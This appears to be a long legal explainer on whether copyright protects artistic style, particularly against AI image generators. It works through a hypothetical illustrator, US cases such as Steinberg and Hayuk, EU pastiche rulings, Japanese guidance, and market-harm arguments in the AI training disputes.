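# Artistic style, copyright and the pressure on AI developers to suppress it

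## What does copyright protect, and why is style left out?

Copyright is an author's legal right to control the copying of a particular work, such as a picture, book, song or film. It does not cover style, the recurring features of line, palette, composition or diction that let people recognise an artist's or writer's work whatever its subject. In the United States, a painter may learn to paint like a living artist and sell the results under his own name. The artist has no copyright claim against him unless he copies what is particular to one of her pictures.

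AI image generators, which make pictures from a written request, can now imitate an artist's style in seconds. Some decline to do so, although the law lets any human painter do it. The U.S. Copyright Office noted in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (July 2024) that OpenAI described its image model DALL·E 3 as designed to decline requests for a picture in a living artist's style.

An invented case helps separate the legal questions. Vera is a living illustrator with 200 published pictures. Most show harbour towns at night, with tiny people under huge skies, drawn in thick, broken ink lines and coloured in rust and pale green. A user makes three pictures with an image generator. The first is a near copy of Vera's best-known print, *The Ferry*, with the same boat, quay and woman holding a lantern in the same spot. The second shows a desert market, a subject Vera never drew, in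 her line and colours. The third shows a mountain railway, also a new subject in her style, and the user sells it as a print by Vera.

### Work, expression and idea

Section 102 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code protects "original works of authorship" once they are fixed in a tangible form. The committee report that accompanied the 1976 statute distinguishes a work from the object that carries it, so a book is a copy of the literary work its author wrote. Vera's copyright in *The Ferry* therefore covers her expression rather than the sheet of paper it is on. Her expression is the particular form she gave the work, including the boat's placement against the quay and the lines she used.

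Subsection (b) excludes from copyright any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", even when a protected work contains it. Lawyers call this the idea–expression distinction. *17.4 Copyright*, a model jury instruction published by the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for California and other western states), explains that only the expression of an idea or fact can be copyrighted. Article 9(2) of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, makes the same distinction in similar words, which UNCTAD's *Copyright Works* reprints with a commentary.

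The word "style" appears in neither text. Courts and officials treat style as unprotected because they see a way of drawing as more like a method or a concept than a picture. The analogy is imperfect, and some judges have counted a shared style towards a finding of copying, but the general rule is settled. In Vera's case, a harbour at night is an idea, the broken ink line and the rust-and-green palette are style, and *The Ferry* is expression.

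### What an infringement claim must show

A plaintiff must prove that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work. The Ninth Circuit's *17.5 Copyright Infringement* takes this test from *Feist*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision. Direct proof of copying is rare, so the law accepts circumstantial proof. Under the Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying*, the plaintiff may show that the defendant had access to her work and that the two works are substantially similar in their original elements. If she cannot show access, she may instead show that the similarity is too striking to be a coincidence. The defendant may answer that he made his work independently, and if the jury believes him, the claim fails however alike the two works look.

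Substantial similarity is the US test of whether a later work took enough protected expression from an earlier one. The Ninth Circuit's *17.19 Substantial Similarity* divides the test into two parts, and the plaintiff has to pass both. The "extrinsic" part is an objective comparison of specific expressive elements, which a judge can decide without a jury. The "intrinsic" part asks whether an ordinary, reasonable audience would find the works substantially similar in their "total concept and feel". The extrinsic part keeps claims based only on style from reaching the jury, because the plaintiff must point to a specific protected element. Without that requirement, the intrinsic part would seem to protect style, since feel is much of what style is. Courts don't protect expression at all when an idea can be expressed in only one way, and when a treatment is standard for its subject, they forbid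 only virtually identical copying.

Even admitted borrowing may not be infringement. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld a jury's finding that the tattoo artist Kat Von D did not infringe the copyright in a 1989 photograph of Miles Davis, although she had based a tattoo on it. In two concurring opinions, judges doubted the two-part test itself and invited a larger panel of the court to reconsider it, according to the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *The Ninth Circuit Affirms Non-Infringement Verdict*.

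A defendant who did copy protected expression can still plead fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Section 107 of the U.S. Code lists four factors for a court to weigh:

- The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education.
- The nature of the copyrighted work, where courts tend to guard a painting or a novel more closely than a factual report.
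- How much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was to the whole.
- The effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

According to the 1976 committee report, no real definition of fair use had ever emerged, and each case must be decided on its own facts. Fair use comes up only once somebody has copied protected expression. If the desert market picture takes nothing but style from any one of Vera's pictures, the person who made it needs no defence for that picture.

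### Why the law leaves style free

The usual justification is that later artists need to be able to use existing styles. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, both told the Copyright Office that stylistic features must stay available for others to build on. Genres consist of shared style, and they grow because people imitate one another. Creative Commons' *The Complex World of Style, Copyright, and Generative AI*, a 2023 essay from the nonprofit behind the free licences of that name, gives examples. The grunge bands of the early 1990s shared sludgy guitars and intense vocals, and Silverchair at times sounded like a mixture of Nirvana and Pearl Jam. *Avatar: The Last Airbender*, an American series, looks so much like Japanese anime that viewers often take it for Japanese. If someone had owned the grunge sound or the anime look, they could have blocked Silverchair's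 music or *Avatar*.

These examples support the rule a little less than the people who cite them would like, because grunge and anime belong to no one in particular and hardly anybody proposes to give them an owner. Vera's complaint is about a combination of features that points to her alone. A defender of the rule can reply that many schools began as one person's style, and that when others first adopt a style, nobody can tell whether it will grow into a movement or stay associated with one person. That seems right, but it does less to justify imitation that starts no school and only supplies substitutes for the original.

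The harder obstacle is defining a style. The Copyright Office observed that in most cases one cannot easily define the elements of an artist's style apart from a particular work. Suppose Vera tried to write out her claim. Woodcut artists also use thick broken outlines, and many 1970s posters use rust and green. If she claimed the combination, a court would have to decide how many of its features an imitator must take, and whether the claim includes the watercolours she made before she developed her present style. If she sued over *The Ferry*, the court could compare it with the defendant's picture, but a claim over a style provides no single work for comparison. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, and her co-signatories told the Office that a style is far too abstract for copyright if one can identify it only by considering several works together.

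Yi (2026) argues in *When Style Becomes Substance* that Congress has already solved a similar problem. US law protects the overall form of a building and the arrangement of its spaces and elements, but not standard features such as arches or whole categories such as art deco. By analogy, Van Gogh could not have owned swirled brushstrokes or vivid colour, but he might have owned his combination of them. The analogy is ingenious, but I doubt it holds. The statute protects the arrangement in one design. It gives the architect no right over a new building that somebody else designs in her style, and such a building is the equivalent of the desert market.

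Artists have a different reply, that leaving style unprotected was once a fair bargain but no longer is. It did artists little harm when few people could imitate a style well and those few worked slowly. Commenters told the Copyright Office that AI removes that limit. One anonymous artist reported that on 29 November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI-generated imitation of McKernan's work. Creative Commons cites a count from *MIT Technology Review* that users of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, had invoked the name of the Polish fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski at least 93,000 times. Yi adds a theoretical worry from the legal scholar Mark Lemley. As people who work with generative AI increasingly contribute the ideas and the machine contributes the expression, a law that protects only expression will reward the wrong part of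 the work.

The reply seriously weakens the argument from later artists, since software that produces thousands of pictures is not an apprentice developing its own style (although the person using it may be). But the problem of definition remains, because more imitations increase Vera's loss without making her style easier to define. The Copyright Office took roughly this position in 2024. It called the artists' concerns serious but declined to recommend property-like rights in style. It pointed to other laws against deceptive imitation and said it might revisit the matter if those proved inadequate. The legal position has not obviously changed since. Knowing Machines' *Is GenAI allowed to produce outputs*, last updated in November 2025, gives the short answer "Probably yes" to the question of whether generative AI may produce work in a human artist's style.

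### How an image model ties a name to a look

An image model learns Vera's style from captioned pictures, without anyone describing the style to it. The developer gathers the pictures and their captions from the web; one dataset behind early versions of Stable Diffusion holds 2.3 billion such pairs. A component called a text encoder turns each caption into numbers. The model also has adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. As the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* explains, training repeatedly shows the model an example, measures its error and changes the weights slightly to reduce that error. In models of the Stable Diffusion type, the task is to recover a picture obscured by random visual noise, using the encoded caption as a clue. If the word "Vera" often appears beside broken ink lines and rust-coloured skies, training strengthens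 the connection between them in the weights, because that connection improves the model's guesses.

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, while the encoded prompt steers each step. In the prompt "a desert market in the style of Vera", the words "a desert market" steer the image towards stalls and sand, and Vera's name steers it towards her line and palette, even if she never drew a desert.

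Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training images three older Stable Diffusion models needed to imitate a style. They counted the training images for each of 400 classical and 400 modern art styles, had the models generate 1,000 pictures per style, and looked for the count at which similarity to the real work jumped. For modern styles, this threshold was 198 images in two of the models and 241 in the third. For classical styles, it was 112 or 185, depending on the model. Vera's 200 pictures are just above the lower threshold for modern styles.

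Those figures do not show that artists with small portfolios are safe from imitation. They describe a group of styles, and the method assumes that every image teaches the model equally. They also count images in the dataset rather than pictures an artist has published, so reposts raise the number and captions that omit the artist's name lower it. The count also depends on which form of the name is searched. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa seemed to have 19 training images until the researchers found 15,850 under "Mossa". The estimates also leave out fine-tuning, in which a user trains an existing model further on a small set of chosen pictures.

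How much an artist's name affects an image also varies with the prompt and the model. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) compared images of the same scenes generated with and without an artist's name. In SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, the two versions had a similarity score of 0.57 when the prompt was short and 0.74 when it was long, so the name had less effect in longer prompts. In two newer models, SD3.5 and FLUX, a name often had little or no effect even in a short prompt. The researchers suspect that the developers had filtered the training data, and they add that users may still be able to get the style by describing it.

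That possibility arises because Vera's style is a pattern across many items in a dataset, some of them perhaps by her imitators. A developer can delete a single item, such as *The Ferry*, before training. But Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removing particular works from the training data does not guarantee that the model will stop producing things that resemble them. Engineers thus face a similar difficulty to lawyers, because a style lacks the clear boundaries of a work.

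### Training, output and name

Arguments about AI and art often merge three events that happen at different times and usually involve different people. A developer copies Vera's pictures to train a model, a user later obtains a picture from the model, and at some point somebody uses her name.

Training copies whole works, so the freedom to imitate a style doesn't settle whether that copying is lawful. The Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that companies presumptively infringe when they copy protected material into training data, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Generative AI Training May Not Qualify for the Fair Use Defense* (2025). The remaining dispute is over fair use, where the Office would count even harm from output that shares only a style, as the National Law Review reported. Courts need not follow the Office's opinion. Whether training was lawful doesn't depend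 on which of the user's three pictures the model produced, or whether it produced any, so the picture of the desert market could be lawful even if the training was not.

A court would assess the output separately, by comparing pictures. It would test the near copy of *The Ferry* for substantial similarity, and Vera would probably win on that point. She would still have to show who did the copying, because the Ninth Circuit requires that the defendant caused the infringement, and that could be the user who typed the prompt or the company that runs the model. Style alone cannot support a copyright claim under the present rule, so Vera would have no claim over the desert market unless she found in it a specific element of a specific picture of hers.

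The mountain railway is no stronger a copyright case than the desert market, but its label leads buyers to believe they are getting a work by Vera. That raises a claim of false endorsement under trademark law, which covers using a person's name or identity in a way that suggests she approved. It also raises the right of publicity, which exists mostly under state law and lets people control the commercial use of their name, likeness or voice.

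The user probably typed her name to get the desert market as well, but no buyer saw the prompt. A named-artist prompt is a request that uses an artist's name to obtain her style, and it remains unsettled whether the law restricts such a prompt by itself. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, told the Copyright Office that publicity and trademark law may apply. A product that declines these prompts does so before there is a picture to compare with *The Ferry* or a buyer to mislead.

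## Where do courts draw the line between a style and a protected work?

If Vera sued over the desert market, both sides could agree that copyright does not protect her style and still disagree about nearly everything else. Style appears only in particular works, so the broken outline that marks *The Ferry* as Vera's is also part of the expression that copyright protects in it. A judge has to decide how much of what the two pictures share is Vera's general way of drawing and how much is specific to *The Ferry*. American judges have made this decision case by case for decades, and their results vary more than the rule suggests.

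The line is hard to draw partly because "style" has several meanings. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, in *Morse v. Fields* (1954), wrote that copyright leaves bare facts free but protects the "style and form" in which an author presents them. In 1996 the same court wrote that copyright does not protect styles, only particular original designs. The two statements are compatible, because the first concerned an author's way of presenting facts and the second a general type of design. Sobel (2024), in *Elements of Style*, notes that the word can mean a genre such as pointillism, the manner that unites one artist's output, or the look of a single work. Anyone may paint in dots, but closely copying the look of one painting is often infringement. The argument over AI is mostly about the second sense, one artist's manner, where the law is least clear.

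### Four American cases

In *Dave Grossman Designs, Inc. v. Bortin* (1972), a company held copyrights in ten statues by the sculptor Ann Entis of children whose faces shared the same dominant features. It sued a competitor over ten similar statues. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois said both sides seemed to misunderstand the law. Grossman appeared to think it owned the general style of Entis's faces, and the competitor appeared to think it could safely copy part of a statue if it put that part in a different setting. The judge explained that Picasso might hold a copyright in his Cubist portrait of three women, but any artist may paint three women in the Cubist manner so long as she does not substantially copy his picture.

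The Picasso passage is weaker authority for the freedom of style than it looks. The judge offered it as an observation, just after refusing to rule for the competitor because the statues were neither so alike nor so different that he could decide without a trial. A company that seemed to be claiming a style could therefore proceed with its copyright claim. Cubism is also an easy example, since many painters worked in it and "three women" is a very general subject. Entis's faces were more like Vera's ink line, a style particular to one artist.

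The competitor also argued that Entis had put the features in the public domain, which made the ten copyrights invalid. He had explained in the magazine *Ceramics Monthly* how to sculpt such faces, with photographs of finished pieces and without the copyright notice that the law then required. The judge called the argument specious because Grossman's rights were in the ten statues, each different enough from Entis's earlier work to count as original, and had never covered the features themselves. By the same reasoning, Vera could publish a lesson on her broken outline for anybody to follow and keep her rights in *The Ferry*.

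In 1987, a New York judge counted a shared style in the artist Saul Steinberg's favour. Steinberg's 1976 cover for *The New Yorker* shows four blocks of Manhattan in detail, then the Hudson River, then the rest of the United States as a nearly empty patch, with China, Japan and Russia as flat shapes on the horizon. Columbia Pictures advertised its film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster that looked east instead of west, across similar blocks and a shrunken Europe to Moscow. Columbia's art director admitted that he had bought Steinberg's poster, hung it in his office and told the artist he hired to use it to make the film poster look more recognisably like New York.

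In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc* (1987), the New York court ruled without a trial that Columbia had copied Steinberg's work. The judge first noted the "striking stylistic relationship" between the posters and called it significant because "style is one ingredient of 'expression'". The judge then compared the details. Both pictures show a view straight down a wide two-way street that crosses two avenues before it reaches a river, although most of New York's cross streets are one-way. Both have a thin band of blue wash for the sky and a red band at the horizon. The water towers, cars and parking-lot sign are easy to confuse, and Columbia's artist had reproduced even the errors in Steinberg's shadows. Steinberg had invented his buildings, so Columbia could not explain the matching façades by saying both artists had drawn the same street.

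The judge's responses to Columbia's defences show where he saw the limits of Steinberg's rights. He accepted that anyone could use the idea of a map drawn by a self-centred city dweller. He also accepted that a drawing of New York would naturally include water towers and lamp posts, but said Steinberg's complaint was about how Columbia had drawn them. When Columbia argued that thin bands of primary colour are a traditional Japanese technique, the judge replied that others may copy an original source but not somebody else's version of it. He also rejected a parody defence, because the poster made no joke about Steinberg's picture and used it to sell an unrelated film.

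The same court reached the opposite result in *Hayuk v. Starbucks Corporation et al* (2016). Maya Hayuk, a Brooklyn artist, paints bright, overlapping rays of colour. She alleged that she had declined an advertising agency's request to make art for a Starbucks campaign. Starbucks then ran Frappuccino advertisements full of bright, overlapping rays. According to TheTMCA's *Court tells Brooklyn Artist to “Fugetaboutit” on Her Copyright Claims against Starbucks*, Hayuk claimed that Starbucks had copied the look and feel of some or all of her works, but she did not say that any particular advertisement infringed any particular painting. She supported her claim by comparing cropped pieces of her paintings with pieces of the advertisements.

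Judge Laura Taylor Swain dismissed the case. Hayuk had argued that Starbucks took the "core" of her works. Steptoe's *Judge Swain Rejects Artist's Copyright Claim Against Starbucks Over Ad Campaign* quotes Swain as saying that Hayuk had cited no precedent for such a claim and had not explained how taking a core differed from taking a style or an idea. The University of Cincinnati Law Review's *Copyright Law* (2016) explains that the judge also thought the idea of overlapping coloured rays could not be separated from Hayuk's expression of it, so protecting the expression would have given her a monopoly over the idea.

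Steinberg and Hayuk both objected to advertisements that used their style without permission. Steinberg could put two whole pictures side by side and point to a shadow that fell the wrong way in both. Hayuk would probably have done better if she had matched her strongest painting to one advertisement, but a judge would still have had much less to compare in a ray of colour than in Steinberg's invented city block.

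The most disputed case concerned music. In 2015 a Los Angeles jury found that "Blurred Lines", a hit by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, infringed Marvin Gaye's 1977 song "Got to Give It Up". The Ninth Circuit largely upheld the verdict in *Williams v. Gaye* (2018). As Sobel records, the majority said that its decision gave nobody a licence to copyright a musical style or "groove". Judge Jacqueline Nguyen dissented, saying that the majority had let Gaye's family copyright a musical style, which no one had managed before. Law professors also disagreed about the verdict. Tim Wu described what the songs shared as general style and wanted the verdict thrown out, while Joseph Fishman thought it was consistent with earlier decisions.

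Appeal judges defer to juries on questions of fact, so *Williams* is better evidence of who decides these cases than of what counts as style. Once a claim has passed the extrinsic test, the claimant can win if the jury simply hears the two works as alike.

### Sobel's argument that copyright already protects some style

Sobel, a researcher at Cornell Tech, thinks judges often decide whether to protect what two works share before they label it. They call it "expression" if they want to protect it and "style" if they don't. On this view, "you can't copyright style" is true by definition, so Vera can't learn anything about her own pictures from it.

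Sobel's positive argument starts from the settled law that copyright may protect a combination of elements that are individually free for anyone to use. In 2000 the Ninth Circuit upheld a finding of infringement based on a combination of five musical elements, none of them protectable alone. Sobel defines style similarly, as the cumulative effect of an artist's many separate choices. Vera's broken line, rust-coloured skies and tiny figures are each free to use, but he argues that someone who copies enough of them together may have copied expression.

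He admits that judges find this hard to apply to pictures. They can divide a novel into plot, dialogue and setting, but a viewer takes in a picture all at once. *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Co* (2005), another decision of the New York district court, concerned a beer advertisement that almost certainly imitated a photograph of a basketball star. Judge Lewis Kaplan, deciding how much of the copied material was protected, concluded that the distinction between idea and expression breaks down in visual art, because part of an artist's idea is to show a subject in a particular way. Sobel relies on this passage. A judge who divides Vera's manner into parts will find only techniques that anyone may use, but one who refuses to divide it may end up protecting the manner itself.

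In *Franklin Mint* (1978), a wildlife artist had given up the copyright in one painting of a cardinal and then painted a similar one. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, found no infringement because an accurate picture of a cardinal leaves the painter few choices. It suggested that a copyright in a Monet would be easier to define. Sobel agrees with the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet that the court confused a convention with reality, since no live cardinal is flat, motionless and shadowless against pure white. But he still finds the decision useful for sorting stylistic choices. Viewers look past some choices and see only the subject, but they notice others as the artist's own, and a court is more likely to treat those as expression.

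Sobel's leading example, *Steinberg*, only partly supports his argument. He says the court focused on the stylistic relationship between the posters and on the elements that made it up, but this requires counting the vantage point, the façades and the parking-lot sign as elements of style. Those are features of one drawing, and Steinberg would not have used them in a picture of a beach. If style means what recurs across an artist's work whatever the subject, only the sketchy line, the spiky lettering and perhaps the bands of colour qualify. The judge, however, said the strongest similarity was in the city blocks.

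If Columbia had instead commissioned a view of Red Square in Steinberg's line and lettering, with no Manhattan in it, it is hard to find a passage in the opinion that would have won him the case. Other people had published many posters showing other places in the manner of Steinberg's New York, and Columbia argued that he had lost his rights by tolerating them. The judge answered that there was no evidence that the posters infringed and that they derived at most from Steinberg's idea. He was not ruling on those posters, but his remark suggests that a claim over the desert market would be weak.

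The lettering supports Sobel's argument less than it first seems to. The judge reasoned that spiky, childlike capitals have no connection with New York except through Steinberg, so only copying could explain why Columbia used them for its street names. This is good evidence that Columbia's artist copied the poster, but it does not settle whether copyright protected the lettering. Sobel himself points out that courts often confuse the similarity that proves copying with the similarity that makes copying unlawful, and this part of *Steinberg* may be an example.

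A more modest version of his argument is sound. Once a defendant has taken the layout and details of a particular work, a judge may treat the copying as more serious if the style is shared too. If the image generator had produced *The Ferry* from a slightly different angle, with a man in place of the woman, the use of Vera's line and palette would help her show that the picture took her expression. It would help her much less if the picture showed a desert market and shared no composition with anything she drew.

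Sobel answers that difficulty more boldly by questioning the requirement that a plaintiff choose one work, which New York district judges have repeatedly applied. In a 2003 case against General Motors, one of them wrote that nothing in the Copyright Act allows an artist to use her whole body of work as the comparison when only "style" connects the pieces. Sobel replies that no appeals court has endorsed the point in a binding opinion, and that judges already look across several works when the plaintiff owns a fictional character. In 1995, a California court stopped Honda from showing a commercial with a James Bond-like hero, relying on traits that Bond had acquired over sixteen films. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit protected the Batmobile, although the car had looked different in the comics, on television and in film.

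Sobel imagines an artist who has published all 500 of her oil paintings in a coffee-table book. A user asks an image generator for page 501. The result is not similar enough to any single painting to infringe, but a reasonable jury could find it substantially similar to the book. Sobel argues that the artist should win, and that it would be strange if she lost the same case only because she had sold her paintings separately.

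This argument is clever, but its example assumes the point in dispute. Sobel stipulates that a jury could find the new picture similar to the book in its protected expression, and he concedes that such similarity might be comparatively rare in practice. If Vera bound her 200 pictures into a volume, the jury would still have to identify what protected expression from it had reappeared in the desert market, and the answer would again be broken lines and rust-coloured skies. Characters give a court something more definite to compare. The Batmobile decision requires a character to have physical as well as conceptual qualities, enough detail to be recognisable wherever it appears, and something especially distinctive about it. A woman with a lantern who appeared in forty of Vera's prints might qualify. But a test that requires consistent traits and allows changes in appearance is uncomfortably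 close to a description of style.

Sobel says he is describing what courts already do, not recommending that the law protect style. He regards the Bond decision as a mistake because the traits it protected were only ideas. The example that opens his article also shows how uncertain a jury's task would be. In 2022 a Reddit user trained a version of Stable Diffusion on 32 illustrations by Hollie Mengert, who works in animation. Sobel sees meaningful similarities between the results and her body of work but cannot say exactly what they are. Mengert thought the model had picked up her brush textures and some of her colours and shapes, but she did not see herself in the characters and said it was not really imitating her style.

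### The first disputes over AI pictures

An artist who claims that AI was used to copy their work must still show what was copied. *Artist Accuses Hachette Of AI-Created Copyright Violations* (Weld, 2025) reports that a freelance artist sued the publisher Hachette in June 2025 over covers for novels by Sandra Brown, alleging that it had used AI to derive them from copyrighted artwork he had made for her books. A federal judge in New York dismissed the claims in July 2026 because the artist had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*. The dismissal is provisional, so a more detailed complaint might still succeed.

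The case suggests that artists will need more than proof of AI use to show infringement. Suppose a designer fed one of Vera's prints into a generator and asked for something similar. That would be excellent evidence that the designer had access to the print and meant to draw on it. But Vera would still have to show that the finished picture contains her protected expression, and a generator can easily change the composition while keeping the mood.

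Writers have had more success in the same court. Naraghi, in *Courts Decline to Short Circuit AI Copyright Claims*, describes a decision that let authors, including the thriller writer David Baldacci, pursue claims that ChatGPT infringes their books when it generates summaries and sequels. The decision did not resolve those claims. One likely reason for the different result is that a sequel reuses characters and events, which are much easier to list in a complaint than the atmosphere of a book cover.

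Defendants have begun to rely on the style rule. EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, says that about 104,000 of its pictures were in the datasets behind Stable Diffusion. It sued Stability AI, the model's developer, along with Runway AI, DeviantArt and Hugging Face. On 12 October 2026 Stability, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court to dismiss the claims, as PayAuthors reported in *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Stability argues that EVOX, in its claim over the model's output, is trying to protect a photographic "look" (white backgrounds, camera height and lighting) rather than any expression. It also argues that users, not Stability, generate the pictures. The court has yet to rule on these arguments, and the hearing is due on 11 January 2027.

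The argument about the "look" seems strong but limited. Sellers photograph all kinds of products against white, and a customer looking at such a picture sees a car and hardly notices the photographer's choices. The reasoning in the cardinal case would give pictures like these thin protection. But photographers also express themselves through choices such as camera height and lighting, and the judge in *Steinberg* cited an old principle that even a simple photograph shows its author's influence. If EVOX can produce an output that repeats the angle, lighting and reflections of one identifiable photograph, calling the similarity a "look" will not defeat the claim. The argument also doesn't address the separate claim that Stability copied whole photographs for training, against which the company relies mainly on fair use and the time limit for suing.

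### Canada, Europe and Japan

Other countries have much the same rule and the same difficulty with it. CIPPIC's *In the Style of…*, a student opinion piece from a Canadian technology-law clinic, reports that courts in Ontario and Quebec have treated style as an idea. The piece objects that style is how an artist depicts something, which lawyers usually call expression. It leaves open whether copyright or some other right should protect style.

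In December 2025, the European Union's highest court addressed how to compare two works in a pair of furniture disputes, *Mio* and *konektra*. It told national courts to ask whether the later object recognisably reproduces creative elements of the protected work, not whether the two give a similar overall impression. A claim based on atmosphere is therefore harder to make than under the American test of "total concept and feel". In a European court, Vera would have to identify creative elements of a particular picture and show that they reappear in the desert market.

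An artist who takes recognisable elements may still have a defence in Europe if the result is a pastiche. In the leading case, the producers of the song "Nur mir" looped about two seconds of rhythm from "Metall auf Metall", which the German band Kraftwerk had released twenty years earlier, in 1977. The litigation lasted more than two decades. During that time, Germany adopted an exception for caricature, parody and pastiche, which has been in force since June 2021. The German Federal Court of Justice then asked what pastiche means.

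The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in April 2026. *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), its press release, sets out the conditions. The new creation must evoke one or more existing works but differ noticeably from them. It may use some of their protected elements, but only for a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with those works. That dialogue may be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. The creator need not have intended a pastiche, so long as a person who knows the earlier work would recognise one. Hidden imitation and plagiarism do not qualify, and the exception does not cover every creative use. The court left the German judges to decide whether "Nur mir" meets these conditions.

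Like fair use, the exception matters only when somebody has taken protected elements of a work. Europeans therefore do not need it merely to imitate a style, even though the ruling refers to open imitation of style. The ruling would help a person who redrew *The Ferry* with robots as passengers, openly in Vera's manner and as a tribute to her. An American court might be less generous, since the judge in *Steinberg* would consider a parody defence only for a work that made fun of the original picture. Columbia's poster would have had a better chance under the European test, although a court could reasonably doubt that an advertisement that borrowed a drawing to look more like New York was in dialogue with that drawing.

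Commentators have mostly welcomed the decision as a victory for artistic reuse, according to Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue*. Migliore's *From Sampling to Generative AI* stresses that pastiche is now an autonomous concept of EU law, so individual countries cannot set their own definitions. It is unclear how far the exception will protect AI pictures. The exception does not require intention, so it should not matter that a model has none. But a user who orders fifty near copies of *The Ferry* for a calendar is not obviously in dialogue with Vera, and the exception does not apply if the calendar conceals where the pictures came from.

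In guidance published in 2024, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs treats style as an idea, so a picture that shares only a creator's style does not infringe. An education ministry official repeated that position in parliament in April 2025, when a member asked about AI pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli. Japanese law also generally lets developers copy works to train a model if nobody is meant to enjoy the expression in those works. Under the guidance, however, that permission may not cover a developer who tunes a model on a single creator's works to reproduce creative expression those works share, rather than only their style.

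The Japanese approach thus accepts that several works can share protected expression. This is close to what Sobel argues for in the United States, though the Japanese approach uses the idea to decide whether training was lawful. Vera's harbour pictures would be a difficult test because most of them have the same little towns, tiny people and enormous skies. Someone who tuned a model on all of them could say he wanted only her style, and a court would have to decide whether the skies were part of that style or protected expression.

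## Can imitating a style count as harm to the artist's market?

Vera has no copyright claim over the desert market picture, but it could still help her in court. Suppose the generator's developer copied her 200 pictures to train its model without asking her. If she sues over that copying, the developer will plead fair use, and under the fourth factor the judge must weigh how the copying affects the market for her pictures or their value. She could then offer the desert market picture, and thousands like it, as evidence of how the copying affected her sales, even if none of them infringed. American judges and officials disagree about whether such evidence should count.

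### The Copyright Office's three kinds of harm

In its May 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office said that AI training could damage an author's market through lost sales, lost licensing and market dilution.

Lost sales are the most familiar kind of market harm. Somebody who can get a near copy of *The Ferry* from a generator may not buy the print. The Office also counted pirated libraries of books, which replace purchases, and AI products that look up an article and summarise it so fully that the reader doesn't need the original.

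Lost licensing means the fees that developers would otherwise have paid for permission. Courts count only licensing markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", because otherwise any unpaid use would count as harm. Some owners do have such a market, such as the stock-picture company Shutterstock, which earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023. But the Office thought direct licensing was most promising for companies with large catalogues, and it accepted that finding and bargaining with an owner can cost more than a work is worth for training. That could easily be true of one illustrator with 200 pictures in a dataset of billions. The Office said that if no licensing market can function, there is no market to harm.

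An artist like Vera would therefore depend heavily on market dilution, the harm from a flood of competing works that need not resemble any one of hers. The Office said, for example, that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, the human-written ones used in training will probably sell fewer copies. It also pointed to the royalty pools that streaming services divide among songs, citing a musician whom New York prosecutors had charged over more than $10 million in royalties from AI-generated songs. He allegedly streamed the songs fraudulently, though, so the case shows little about whether real listeners prefer them.

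The Office then applied the idea to style, writing that stylistic imitation made possible by training "may impact the creator's market" even when an output is not substantially similar to any particular work. It quoted the Writers Guild of America's fear that writers would have to compete with scripts from systems trained on their own work. It also suggested that the 2025 craze for AI pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli could deprive the studio of licensing deals. The Office admitted that dilution was "uncharted territory" and relied mainly on the wording of the statute, which refers to any "effect" on the market and does not limit this to effects caused by copies.

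The Office issued the report as a "pre-publication version" on 9 May 2025, less than a day before the government dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter. According to Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*, the Office promised a final version with no substantive changes, and the report should carry some persuasive authority in the meantime. The final version had not appeared by July 2025 (HHR Art Law, *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI*, 2025).

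In September 2026, the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) still cited the May 2025 text and described Perlmutter as challenging her removal. The department told a New York court that her view deserved no deference, relying on *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. The report can therefore influence judges only as far as its reasoning convinces them.

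### The split between *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

In June 2025, two federal judges in Northern California ruled within days of each other on whether developers may train language models on books. Both ruled for the developer on that question. Both considered the training transformative, meaning that it used the books for a new purpose, but they disagreed about market harm.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that competition from new works did not count as market harm. He compared training with human learning and wrote that it would be "unthinkable" to make people pay for a book each time they later drew on it to write something new. Training had not given the public exact copies or infringing imitations of the authors' books. In July 2025, Anthropic asked for permission to appeal early to the Ninth Circuit, as The Global Legal Post's *Anthropic, Meta fair use rulings in AI training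 expose judicial split* reported. But Alsup had also ruled against Anthropic over pirated books, and *Training on Trial* (2026), a law journal article, reports that this part of the case led to one of the largest settlements in American copyright litigation.

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thirteen authors sued Meta over its Llama models. According to the law firm Fross Zelnick, Judge Vince Chhabria thought that Judge Alsup had dismissed the harm AI could do to authors' markets. Chhabria rejected two of the three kinds of harm on the Copyright Office's list. Mondaq's *From Input to Impact* explains that the authors had no evidence that Llama could reproduce more than about 50 words of their books at a time, and that Chhabria found their claim to lost licence fees circular. The Office had been more receptive to the licensing argument than Chhabria was.

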